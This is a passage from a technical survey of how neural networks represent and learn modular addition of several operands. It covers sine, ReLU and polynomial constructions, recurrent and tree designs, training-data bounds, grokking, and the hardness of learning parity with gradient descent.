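If biases rather than the tables supply the constants, the same 2k neurons work for every length up to k. They fail once T reaches kp, because no further pair switches on, so r stays at p or above and the network always answers p − 1. Without biases, the thresholds change with the length, so a step at T = 5 for three operands is at T = 10 for six.

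Huang and Li build a very different ReLU network, which approximates cosines with many short line segments and multiplies them. Their theorem requires a width of at least 64·p·k^(k/2+2)·4.67^k, or about 1.5 million neurons for k = 3 and p = 5. They designed the network to guarantee a certain margin relative to the size of the weights, which is harder than only giving correct answers. They also attribute the exponential growth in width to their method of proof, since their trained ReLU networks had larger margins at smaller widths.

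Training doesn't seem to favour the compact design. The two-operand ReLU networks described earlier learned periodic tables, not straight lines. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with several activations on modular addition and found that those with ReLU learned frequencies in much the same order as those with a polynomial activation. The same was true of networks with tanh (an S-shaped function) for three operands and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) for two. With tanh for two operands and GELU for three, the networks seemed to learn several frequencies at once. They point out that the power series of tanh has no z² term and that of GELU has no z³ term, so in these two cases the activation doesn't directly provide the power of z that their theory relies on.

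### Adding one number at a time

A recurrent network reads the operands in order and uses the same weights at every step. Marchetti and colleagues build one with the squaring activation out of the exact two-operand network. Let L be the matrix of that network's tables for the first operand, R the matrix for the second and W its output weights. Writing each operand as its one-hot vector x, the recurrent network works as follows:

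1. Compute h₂ = (Lx₁ + Rx₂)², squaring every entry.
2. For each further operand, compute hᵢ = (LWhᵢ₋₁ + Rxᵢ)².
3. After the last operand, output Whₖ.

The second step works because the two-operand network's output can serve as its next input. With W divided by 1.5p, the logits equal the one-hot vector of the sum minus 1/p in every entry. The cosines in L add up to zero over all residues, so subtracting this constant has no effect. Applying L to Wh₂ therefore gives the same result as looking up a₁ + a₂ in the tables, and the next squaring adds a₃.

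No activation comes between W and L, so they merge into one matrix M = LW, which connects each step's hidden neurons to the next step's. Cosines of different frequencies are orthogonal, so M connects only neurons that share a frequency. For p = 23, the network has 66 neurons in 11 groups of six, and only 396 of the 4,356 entries in M are nonzero.

The width stays at 3(p − 1) for any number of operands k, but the number of steps grows with k. The Waring bound covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and each step here only has to isolate a product of two cosines.

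Ranking the correct sum highest is not enough when steps are chained, because each step's whole output feeds into the next. The three-neuron version for two operands, for example, would also pass on its false peaks. The exact network outputs only the spike at the correct sum.

### Adding in pairs

The additions can also follow a tree, as in ((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈)). Marchetti and colleagues place k/2 copies of the two-operand network side by side in the first hidden layer, k/4 in the second and so on. Each copy after the first layer receives the outputs of two copies in the previous layer, and the output and input matrices between layers merge as before. When k is a power of 2, this takes log₂ k hidden layers. For other k, one can pad the list with zeros.

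With eight operands and p = 23, the three hidden layers have 264, 132 and 66 neurons, for a total of 462. A single hidden layer with the exact power construction needs 12,672. The tree performs the same k − 1 additions as the recurrent network, but in fewer steps and with wider layers. Its first layer has 3(p − 1)·k/2 neurons. Marchetti and colleagues count the width per intermediate sum, so they describe it as independent of k.

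Both constructions require only that additions can be grouped in any way, so they extend to other finite groups, including those where order matters, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. For a group with n elements, the width per intermediate result is at most of order n^(3/2).

Liu and colleagues had used the same divide-and-conquer idea for transformers. They prove that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can reproduce any finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed number of possible states and updates its state with each input. A running sum modulo p is such a machine with p states, and the feed-forward layers then need a width of order p². For modular counters, a single transformer layer is enough.

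### What trained recurrent networks do

The recurrent and tree constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge this and offer one experiment as partial evidence that it can. They trained recurrent networks to add pairs of numbers, summing the first entries and the second entries separately with the same modulus. The networks learned one frequency component at a time, and the matrix between steps became approximately block-diagonal, as in the construction. The researchers think far more evidence is needed to show that training finds such solutions reliably.

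Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, examined a simpler case in more detail. He trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden units and the tanh activation to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. The same six frequencies dominated the input tables, the hidden states and the output weights. Twelve dimensions of the output matrix, two for each frequency, were enough for full accuracy. The projections of the final hidden state onto these dimensions matched waves in a₁ + a₂ to within 2%.

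Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output matrix. Accuracy stayed at or above 99.4% when any single frequency was removed. When he removed them cumulatively, accuracy was 100% with two gone, 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four and 0.885%, which is chance, with all six. So the network used these frequencies but didn't need all six for full accuracy. But it performed only one addition per input, so the experiment doesn't test whether a recurrent network reuses its result to add a third number.

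*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) goes beyond two operands. It describes 90 recurrent networks trained to read three numbers from 0 to 2 and report whether their sum was a multiple of 3. The networks differed in activation, time constant, noise and random seed. In some, the state moved steadily around a circle and each input shifted its position by a nearly fixed amount, much like the rotation picture of modular addition. Others settled into fixed states arranged as a hexagon, a grid or a line. The line suggests that the network tracks the ordinary sum, which here ranges only from 0 to 6, and reduces it modulo 3 at the output. Many mechanisms can solve such a small task, and the variety may not carry over to larger k and p.

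### Testing on longer sums

The sine and ReLU results also lead to predictions about length generalisation, meaning accuracy on sums with more operands than any in training. Huang and Li tested this with two-layer networks of 1,024 neurons for p = 53 and p = 97. They trained the networks on a mix of sums with 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 operands. The test sets included sums with 14 operands, a length within the training range but not used in training, and sums with lengths from 38 to 811.

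Once the training set reached 8,000 examples, the sine networks made no mistakes at the training lengths and almost none at the new ones. The ReLU networks had trouble even at the training lengths and fell to chance at the longer ones. Neither kind had biases. In a separate comparison, adding biases to the sine networks kept their accuracy high over a wider range of lengths and weight-decay settings. For these results, Huang and Li chose the weight decay that gave each activation its highest accuracy at each length.

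With p = 97, no training sum exceeds 19 × 96 = 1,824, while 811 random operands add up to about 38,900 on average. The sine networks still succeed because sine repeats over that whole range, so a network that has learned the right frequency in its weights needs no further training to handle the larger sums.

The failure of the ReLU networks is less fully explained. Width alone is not the reason, since the lower bound for 811 operands is only 8 neurons for p = 97 and 14 for p = 53. All seven training lengths differ modulo p, so a bias-free ReLU network can't be exact on any two of them. But the proof of this relies on inputs made entirely of ones, which almost never occur among random operands, so it can't by itself explain accuracy near chance. With biases, the 2k construction would handle every length up to 19 with 38 neurons. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure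 at the training lengths came from the missing biases and how much from training.

Shallow transformers have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues found that gradient descent finds shallow solutions for many finite-state machines, but these solutions worked poorly at lengths not seen in training. When the transformers were trained to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent positions, they learned step-by-step solutions like those of a recurrent network.

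### Widths and depths compared

The table assumes an odd p. "Exact" means that all wrong answers tie, and "correct" means that the right answer always scores highest.

| Design | Width | Depth | What is proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power activation z^k | (k + 1)·2^(k−1)·(p − 1)/2 | 1 hidden layer | Exact for k operands |
| Sine, no bias | 2 | 1 hidden layer | Correct for one chosen k |
| Sine, with bias | 2 | 1 hidden layer | Correct for every k |
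| Sine, no bias, all frequencies | (p − 1)/2 | 1 hidden layer | Correct on a fraction 1 − 1/p of inputs for every k |
| ReLU, sum then wrap | 2k | 1 hidden layer | Correct for k operands; with biases, for any number up to k |
| Any ReLU network with shared embeddings | At least (k − p)/(p + 2) | 1 hidden layer | Necessary for correctness at length k |
| Recurrent, squaring | 3(p − 1) | k − 1 steps | Exact for every k |
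| Tree, squaring | 3(p − 1)·k/2 in the first layer, then halving | log₂ k hidden layers | Exact when k is a power of 2 |

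## Estimating how many training examples are needed

The number of examples needed ranges from zero, for a learner with the rule for addition built in, to all p^k, for a learner that assumes nothing about unseen inputs. Neural networks fall between these extremes. The number they need depends on how many functions a network of a given size could fit, and on which of the networks that fit the examples is produced by training.

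Experiments have set only loose upper limits, because most of them train on half of all inputs. This was also the share in the three runs in which Li and colleagues found cosine weights in networks with the power activation z^k:

| Operands k | Modulus p | All inputs | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 97 | 912,673 | 456,000 | 595,968 | 0.8 |
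| 4 | 47 | 4,879,681 | 2.44 million | 691,840 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 23 | 6,436,343 | 3.22 million | 777,216 | 4.1 |

Training on a random half of the examples also makes the test easier than it looks, because nearly every sum in the test has already occurred in training with its operands rearranged. Four different operands can be arranged in 24 orders. If one of these orders is in the test set, the chance that none of the other 23 is in the training set is about one in 8 million. The network still has to learn that order doesn't matter, because it has separate tables for each position.

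### Counting what a network could fit

If a network could fit *any* labels on its training set, fitting the true ones is no evidence that it will be right on other inputs. The Natarajan dimension measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that passes the following test. Each input can be assigned two different candidate answers so that, for every way of choosing one candidate per input, some setting of the weights produces exactly those choices. A network that gives every input the same answer, with the weights determining which answer, has dimension 1 because it can't answer two inputs independently.

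Huang and Li prove that the dimension of two-layer networks with shared embeddings is at most about H·p. With n random training examples, the error on new inputs therefore exceeds the training error by at most about √(H·p/n), whatever the weights. About H·p examples are enough for a fixed target error, up to constants and logarithms. Each neuron has p table entries and p output weights, so this is roughly one example for every two weights. The result covers ReLU, sine, the power activation z^k and several smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

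For sine networks, the proof works by counting:

1. A prediction depends only on which of any two logits is higher, so it is enough to count the patterns of such comparisons that the weights can produce.
2. A neuron outputs the sine of a sum of k table entries. The addition formulas turn this into a polynomial of degree at most k in the sines and cosines of the entries.
3. Each comparison is then the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k + 1 in 3Hp variables. A classical theorem limits the number of sign patterns to roughly n^(3Hp), times factors that don't involve n.
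4. A set of n inputs that the network can answer either way needs 2^n patterns, so n can't exceed H·p by more than a constant and logarithms.

The estimate depends only logarithmically on the number of operands, because that number affects only the degree of the polynomials. Some limit on the number of operands is still necessary, because without one a single sine neuron can produce any yes/no pattern on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen whole numbers.

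Two sine neurons can add k numbers, so H can stay constant and the bound becomes about p examples. With p = 97, ten operands have about 7 × 10^19 possible inputs, yet the bound is only slightly higher than for three operands.

These results show how the number of examples needed grows, but they don't give usable counts. For two sine neurons, three operands and p = 97, the constants in the proof give an upper bound on the dimension of more than 20,000, over 100 times H·p = 194. Guaranteeing a low error takes many times more examples than that upper bound.

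### Why fewer than about p examples can't be enough

Huang and Li also prove a lower bound of order p on the number of training examples. The bound applies to every learner for which renaming the labels in the training set renames the predictions in the same way and changes nothing else. Gradient descent and Adam have this property when the output weights are initialized independently from the same distribution.

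Suppose K of the p answers never occur in the training set. A symmetric learner can match the missing labels to the missing sums no better than chance, so its error is on average at least (K − 1)/p. For p = 97, a training set of 97 random examples leaves about 35 answers unseen, so the average error is at least 36%. For large p, reaching an error of 1% takes at least 3.6p examples.

The only property of addition this argument uses is that all sums are equally likely. The resulting bound depends only on how many examples are needed to see the labels, so it doesn't grow with k. Together with the upper bound, it shows that fitting sine networks of constant width requires p training examples, up to logarithmic factors.

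### The exact power networks

The H·p figure doesn't apply to the exact power networks of Marchetti and colleagues. Those networks flip the sign of one operand's table while leaving the others unchanged, which is impossible when all positions share a table. They belong to a larger family of networks, which have (k + 1)·H·p weights instead of 2·H·p and can also compute functions that depend on the order of the operands.

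A more general theorem in the appendix of Huang and Li is of some help. For a piecewise-polynomial activation of fixed degree, it limits the Natarajan dimension of any two-layer network to about its number of weights. One can treat the k one-hot vectors as a single input with k·p entries, which suggests a need for about (k + 1)·H·p examples. With the constants and logarithms left out, this is only a rule of thumb. For p = 23 it gives:

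| Operands k | Exact width H | Estimated examples (k + 1)·H·p | All inputs p^k | Share of all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 66 | 4,554 | 529 | over 100% |
| 3 | 176 | 16,192 | 12,167 | over 100% |
| 4 | 440 | 50,600 | 279,841 | 18% |
| 5 | 1,056 | 145,728 | 6,436,343 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 2,464 | 396,704 | 148,035,889 | 0.3% |

For two or three operands, the estimate exceeds the number of possible inputs, so it is useless. It becomes informative from four operands on, because each further operand multiplies the number of inputs by 23 but the estimate by only about 3. By this estimate, training on half of all inputs is far more than necessary at k = 5.

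Counting weights can't be the whole explanation, however. The four-operand network in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* generalised from about 7,300 examples with 275,000 weights.

### Wide networks: margins instead of weights

For wide networks, Huang and Li give an error bound that depends on a margin instead of the number of neurons, so adding neurons doesn't weaken it. To compute the margin for a sine network, they find the smallest gap on the training set between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, then divide it by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer. This margin uses a different norm from the one behind γ*. If it is at least some fixed constant and the network has at least 2p neurons, the error on new inputs is at most about p/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

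The bound requires about p² examples for any number of operands. That is every possible input with two operands, but only about 1% of the inputs with three operands and p = 97.

Some sine networks satisfy the margin condition. In the network with 2p neurons and all frequencies, the correct answer leads by p, and the absolute output weights for each answer add up to at most √2·p, so the quotient of the lead and this sum is at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If a wide network used only frequency 1, the quotient would be about 0.0015 for p = 97. Spreading the neurons over many frequencies therefore improves the guarantee.

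The earlier experiment on long sums agrees better with the p² bound than with an estimate based on the number of weights. With p = 97, its sine networks learned from 8,000 examples, which is close to p² (9,409) and far below H·p (about 99,000). The match with p² is partly luck, because the bound leaves out constants.

For ReLU networks, the corresponding bound on the error is

p · k^(1.5k+2.5) · 6.34^k · √(k/n),

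up to logarithms. The factor that depends on k is about 1,800 for two operands, 560,000 for three and 200 million for four. Because n is under a square root, the required data grows with the square of this factor. With three operands, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 9 × 10^11 · p², which is more than all p³ inputs unless p is close to a trillion.

Huang and Li call this factor an artifact of their proof, which relies on the very wide ReLU network described earlier. The compact ReLU network with 2k neurons supports their view, because all its positions share the same tables and so the counting bound applies to it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about 2k·p examples are enough for any ReLU network of that width that fits those examples. For three operands and p = 97, this gives 582 examples.

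### Sine and ReLU networks on the same data

Huang and Li also trained sine and ReLU networks that differed only in their activation, keeping width, training set and optimizer settings the same. The tasks included adding two numbers modulo 307 and four numbers modulo 53, and training lasted for up to 300,000 passes through the data. The sine networks were more accurate on both training and test inputs and reached a given accuracy with fewer neurons.

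On a fixed training set, narrower networks of both kinds did better on new inputs, as long as they were wide enough to train. This is consistent with a data requirement proportional to H·p. But the bound has the same form for both activations, so it doesn't explain why sine networks did better at equal width.

In the experiments with wide networks, moderate increases in weight decay raised both the normalised margins and the test accuracy. Too much weight decay lowered even the training accuracy. The margin in these measurements is the value that 99.5% of the training examples exceed, because a few outliers often determine the smallest margin.

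They found a similar advantage in a one-layer transformer that added three numbers modulo 97. The transformer reached high test accuracy from substantially fewer examples when the activation function in its feed-forward layer was sine than when it was ReLU or GELU. The training sets had between 4,000 and 24,000 examples, or 0.4% to 2.6% of all inputs, which is a much harder test of generalisation than training on a random half of them.

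### Why early training needs a large share of the table

All the upper bounds so far concern networks that already fit their training data. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how the data requirement changes during training, for networks that add two numbers and use the squaring activation.

Early in training, the weights of a wide network have changed little, and its output changes almost linearly with them. The network then behaves like a kernel method. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, and the initial weights determine the similarity measure independently of the labels. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a method needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs 0.

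This is because one-hot inputs and random initial weights make training symmetric with respect to how the numbers are labeled. If one shuffles the names of the first operands, the second operands and the answers, gradient descent does equally well on average on the shuffled addition table. A kernel method that could learn addition would therefore also have to learn every shuffled version of it. But with n examples, its predictions are combinations of only n similarity functions, which don't depend on the examples' answers. These n functions can't approximate all the shuffled tables unless n is comparable to the size of the table.

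The following argument is informal and does not come from the paper. On average over the initial weights, the similarity of two pairs depends only on how many operands they share. For normally distributed weights, the output layer contributes 4, 6 or 12 to the similarity when the pairs share no, one or both operands. Suppose p = 7 and the unseen pair is 3 and 5, whose sum is 1. The most similar training pairs share either the 3 or the 5 but not both, so none of them has the answer 1. Kernel regression raises the scores of the answers to similar training pairs, so here it favours wrong answers. This would explain why networks that have only memorised their training pairs can score 0 on new ones, which is worse than guessing.

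A better method would use the similar pairs to rule out answers. With half of all pairs in the training set, each wrong answer still has a one-in-four chance of remaining. For p = 97, that leaves about 24 wrong answers along with the correct one.

Mohamadi and colleagues also state that, for sums with any number of terms, the kernel method again needs at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. For k operands, this is on the order of p^k examples, compared with about p for sine networks of constant width. The number of examples needed by a network that stays in the early phase therefore grows exponentially with k.

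The lower bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. A network can have a large squared error and still rank the correct answer first. A bound on accuracy remains a conjecture.

### After the early phase

Networks that leave the kernel phase can learn from fewer pairs. For networks whose width is proportional to p (at least 8p), Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about p^(5/3) training pairs are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The network must fit those pairs, and its margin must be within a constant factor of the largest possible under the same limit on the absolute value of each weight. A bound based on the number of weights would be useless here, because a network of width 8p has 24p² weights and the addition table has only p² entries.

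The reduction in data is modest for the values of p people train on. The experiments used 2p^(5/3) pairs, which is 44% of all p² pairs for p = 97 and would still be 20% for p near 1,000.

In both two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, the similarity measure barely changed until the network had fitted its training set, then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights narrowed or closed the gap between fitting and generalising, but slowed training. These results support the view that grokking is a late exit from the kernel phase.

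The paper's evidence that gradient descent finds the right kind of network is experimental. With a tiny penalty on the largest weight, the trained networks generalised, and their largest weight didn't grow with p. The paper also cites a theorem by Lyu and Li to argue that gradient descent will eventually generalise with enough data. But that theorem uses the Euclidean norm and guarantees only convergence to a point that meets the first-order conditions, while the p^(5/3) bound assumes a nearly maximal margin in a different norm.

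### Grokking with two to five operands

Li and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on half of all inputs, and the grokking delay between fitting and generalising shrank as k rose from 2 to 5. One might expect the delay to grow with k instead if the kernel phase needs a constant fraction of the p^k inputs.

They suggest that larger sums are too complex for a network of fixed size to fit while it stays in the kernel phase. The network has to learn useful features to fit the training set at all, so the two stages move closer together.

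The experiment can't confirm this because p fell from 97 to 5 as k rose, and the datasets still ranged from 3,125 to 29,791 inputs. The last column of the table extends the elimination argument to k operands. For a new input, each wrong answer conflicts with k inputs that differ from the new one in a single operand, and it remains possible if all k are missing from the training half.

| Operands k | Modulus p | All inputs | Training examples per answer | Wrong answers left after elimination |
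| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97 | 9,409 | 48.5 | 24 |
| 3 | 31 | 29,791 | 480.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 11 | 14,641 | 665.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 312.5 | 0.1 |

With five operands and p = 5, one could fill in almost the entire missing half by elimination, without knowing any arithmetic, but this would not work with two operands and p = 97. There is no evidence that the transformers used elimination, but the four tasks differ in more than the number of operands. Keeping p at 11 for every k would remove this confound, though the datasets would then range from 121 to 161,051 inputs.

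### Enough data doesn't guarantee successful training

The narrowest networks have the smallest bounds on required data, but they are also the hardest to train. In Huang and Li's matched experiments, the advantage of sine over ReLU grew as the networks became narrower, until optimization began to fail. A theorem about every two-neuron sine network that fits the data is useful only if training finds such a network.

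Wide networks fit the training examples easily, but many different sets of weights fit the same examples, and the optimizer determines which set training produces. With three operands and p = 97, sine networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent improved much more slowly after fitting the training set than those trained with AdamW, and never reached the same test accuracy. For ReLU networks, the two optimizers gave nearly the same result.

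In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks with 512 neurons each to add two numbers modulo 31, using update steps of fixed length. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 networks classified every training pair correctly, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same steps, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 0 to above 90%.

At intervals, they also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs and never putting the layer into the network. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did. The training pairs were sufficient from the start, and the hidden neurons became good enough before the network reached 90% accuracy.

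Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that this can happen in wide ReLU networks. In one theorem, the network trains on nearly half of all pairs for a prime p of at least 101, and its accuracy on the rest goes from 0 to 100% while the loss hardly changes. However, the proof starts from specially constructed weights, and they don't prove that training from random weights ever reaches such weights. The theorem also covers only two operands. For three or more, none of the data bounds above comes with a proof that gradient descent from random weights finds a network the bound applies to.

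## Why parity-like sums are hard for gradient training

Even with enough neurons and examples, a network can fail because gradient descent never reaches the right weights. The standard example is parity, the case p = 2. But the classical hardness results concern the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits, so they apply only partly to adding k given numbers.

### Different parities are uncorrelated

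Each of n bits takes the value +1 or −1. For a set S of positions, the parity χ_S is the product of the bits in S, and there are 2^n such sets. Multiplying two parities cancels the bits that occur in both, because each bit's square is 1. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The same is true of the product of any two different parities, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

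Kearns (1998) turned this into a hardness result with the statistical query (SQ) model. An SQ learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average to within a small tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. The average depends on the target χ_S only through the correlation of χ_S with some function g of the input, where g takes values between −1 and 1. Because the parities are orthogonal, the squared correlations of g with all 2^n of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ in absolute value, and for all the others, reporting the correlation as 0 is within the tolerance.

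With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 parities. At a tolerance of 0.01, an answer of 0 rules out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner may need about 105 queries, which is still manageable. With n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001, it may need about 10^24 queries.

### How little a gradient reveals

A gradient is also an average over the data. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much it depends on the target parity. Take a network with a single output f and use half the squared error as the loss. The derivative with respect to a weight w is

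average of (f · ∂f/∂w) − average of (χ_S · ∂f/∂w).

The first average is the same for every target. The second is the correlation of the target with the function ∂f/∂w, and its squares over all 2^n parities add up to the average square of ∂f/∂w. Let G² be the average squared length of the gradient of f over all inputs. Adding up the weights and averaging over the targets then gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2^n.

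The part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/1,024 for n = 20, G/32,768 for n = 30, and about 10⁻¹⁵ · G for n = 100. The bound also holds for wider or deeper networks, because the architecture affects it only through G.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, which adds noise of roughly G/√B. For n = 20, reducing the noise to the level of the signal takes a batch of about a million examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

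Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 10n hidden neurons, more than enough to represent any parity, on the parity of a randomly chosen set. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in reasonable time.

To show that a whole training run fails, and not only that the gradient is small at one point, Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, compare a run on the true labels with a run on coin flips. The two gradients differ very little at every step. If each step also adds a little random noise, the two runs end with almost the same distribution of weights. The run on coin flips can't have learned anything about the target, so the run on the true labels has learned almost nothing about it either. This argument works for any network and any starting weights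 chosen without knowledge of the target.

The proof relies on gradients averaged over large batches. It fails for stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, where Abbe and Sandon construct a network and starting weights that let training imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that solves parity. Nobody would train such a network in practice, but the construction disproves the general claim that gradient methods can't learn parities.

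### The same parity from 30 examples

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, finds an unknown parity easily. Write the bits as 0 and 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Every example is then a linear equation modulo 2. With three bits, suppose that 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

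The first and third give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The label is the parity of the first and third bits.

For n = 20, 20 random examples determine S about 29% of the time, and 30 do so about 99.9% of the time. Abbe and Sandon state that n plus a multiple of log n examples are enough in general. The difficulty is therefore not a lack of data. Elimination combines individual equations exactly, but a gradient averages over them, and the average is nearly the same for every parity.

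### Unknown coefficients modulo p

For a larger modulus, the counterpart of an unknown set is an unknown list of coefficients in c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ. The counterpart of a parity is the function

χ_c(a) = exp(2πi(c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ)/p),

a point on the unit circle whose angle is the weighted sum. To correlate the functions for two coefficient lists c and c′, subtract the lists and average the result over all inputs. The average splits into one factor per operand. If cₛ and c′ₛ differ, the factor for operand s is an average of p evenly spaced points on the circle, which is 0. All p^k functions are therefore uncorrelated.

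This class grows much faster than the class of parities. Five operands modulo 23 give 6.4 million functions, which is between the number of parities on 22 bits and the number on 23 bits. Twenty operands modulo 97 give about 5 × 10^39 functions, compared with about a million parities on 20 bits.

The proofs are more complicated for actual labels, which are real numbers rather than points on a circle. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues point out in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) that the real-valued versions of the functions are only approximately orthogonal. They cite a theorem by Yang that a statistical query (SQ) learner needs a running time of order p^((k−1)/2) to predict a real-valued function of the weighted sum much better than chance. That is about 7 × 10^18 for k = 20 and p = 97, but only 529 for k = 5 and p = 23.

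Their own proofs cover a single unknown multiplier, the function ax mod p. For this function, the variance of the gradient is about 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors, and a gradient method needs more than about p^(1/6) steps to learn it. For p = 97 that is only about two steps, so the result matters for the huge primes used in cryptography but not for the moduli in grokking experiments.

Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, covers many operands and a broad range of losses, with a variance of about p^(1−k/2). For the one-hot answers and squared error used with the power networks, a direct calculation that is not in these papers gives a stronger bound:

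variance of the gradient across coefficient lists ≤ G²/(p^k − 1),

where G² now covers all p logits. The target for answer q is a sum of the waves χ_c, χ_2c, χ_3c and so on, each multiplied by a constant, and the argument for parities applies to each wave. For k = 5 and p = 23, the part of the gradient that depends on the coefficients is typically at most G/2,537.

Elimination also works modulo p because p is prime. With p = 97, k random examples determine k coefficients about 99% of the time. Small random errors in the labels make the problem much harder. This noisy version is called learning with errors, and recent encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on its difficulty. Takhanov puts the variance of the gradient at around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for realistic sizes.

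All of this assumes inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to p − 1. If the inputs come only from 0 to b − 1, Takhanov's bound becomes about p · b^(−k/2). For k = 20 and p = 97, restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 raises the bound from about 10⁻¹⁸ to about 0.09. This weaker bound no longer guarantees that the gradient is useless, though it doesn't prove that the gradient is useful. Changing the training inputs may therefore avoid the problem, and curricula, which start with easier sums, use this approach.

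### One fixed sum is a different problem

In plain addition, every coefficient is known to be 1, so the class contains a single function. Dividing G² by the size of the class then leaves G², which is no restriction. In the SQ model the task is trivial, since the learner can output the function without making any queries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty of parity to the random choice of the set of bits, and say that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

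Ordinary random starting weights treat all input positions alike, so a network has the same chance of learning the parity of the first ten bits as that of any other ten. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to turn a hardness result about random sets of bits into one about a given set S. The argument weakens as S approaches the full set, which corresponds to adding all the operands, because fewer sets have the same size as S. With n = 20, there are 184,756 sets of ten bits, but only 20 sets of nineteen and one set of twenty.

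In experiments, the full parity doesn't look easy to learn. Abbe and Sandon drew images of a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each square black with probability ½ and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons fitted 1,000 such images but did no better than guessing on new ones, whereas Gaussian elimination needs fewer than 200 images to learn the parity.

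### Fixed parities with Gaussian starting weights

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that gradient training fails on each fixed parity, including the parity of all input bits. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and independent Gaussian initial weights. Each training step uses the exact gradient over all inputs plus Gaussian noise. The loss is the negative correlation between output and target, so a perfect network has loss −1 and a network with all weights 0 has loss 0.

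For a parity with k relevant bits, the loss after training is still within e^(−k/18) of 0 with high probability, unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in k. Since k + 1 ReLU neurons can represent the parity exactly, the difficulty is not due to a lack of neurons.

The proof examines the correlation between the parity and a weighted vote, the function that is 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is positive and 0 otherwise. These correlations determine the gradient of a ReLU neuron. If all the weights are equal, the correlation with the full parity shrinks only like 1/√k and is about 0.04 for 101 bits. With Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir show that the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), so the correlation is typically less than 0.00001 for 101 bits. The gradient is therefore far smaller than the added noise almost everywhere, and the weights drift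 at random and are very unlikely to reach the rare region where the gradient is large.

The theorem's constants make it much weaker than what experiments show. With 1,000 neurons, 10,000 steps, and a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the starting weights and the noise, it applies only when there are at least about 1,100 relevant bits, but in experiments training is already difficult with a few dozen.

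The proof also covers only a narrow kind of training. For squared error, it works only for a single ReLU neuron. Such a neuron could lower the loss from 1 to about 1 − 1/(8k²) for even k, but training leaves the loss exponentially close to 1. The question remains open for wider networks with squared error, and for stochastic gradient descent with any loss. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad range of architectures.

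### Starting weights of +1 and −1

The full parity can become easy to learn if every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, instead of being drawn from a Gaussian. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) use this initialization and train only the output weights, with the same correlation loss. One step of full gradient descent then classifies every input correctly if the width is at least of order n⁴ for ReLU, or n² for a ReLU capped at 5.

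The output of a neuron with weights r₁ to rₙ, each +1 or −1, depends only on the sum of the terms zᵢ = rᵢxᵢ. This sum equals n minus twice the number of negative zᵢ, and that number also determines the parity of the zᵢ. Averaged over all inputs, the correlation between the ReLU output and this parity shrinks only like 1/√n and is about 0.057 for n = 50. The parity of the original bits is the parity of the zᵢ times r₁r₂…rₙ, so the first gradient step sets each output weight to r₁r₂…rₙ times a common constant. The exact power networks combine sign patterns and output signs in the same way, but with ReLU, polynomially many randomly chosen patterns are enough.

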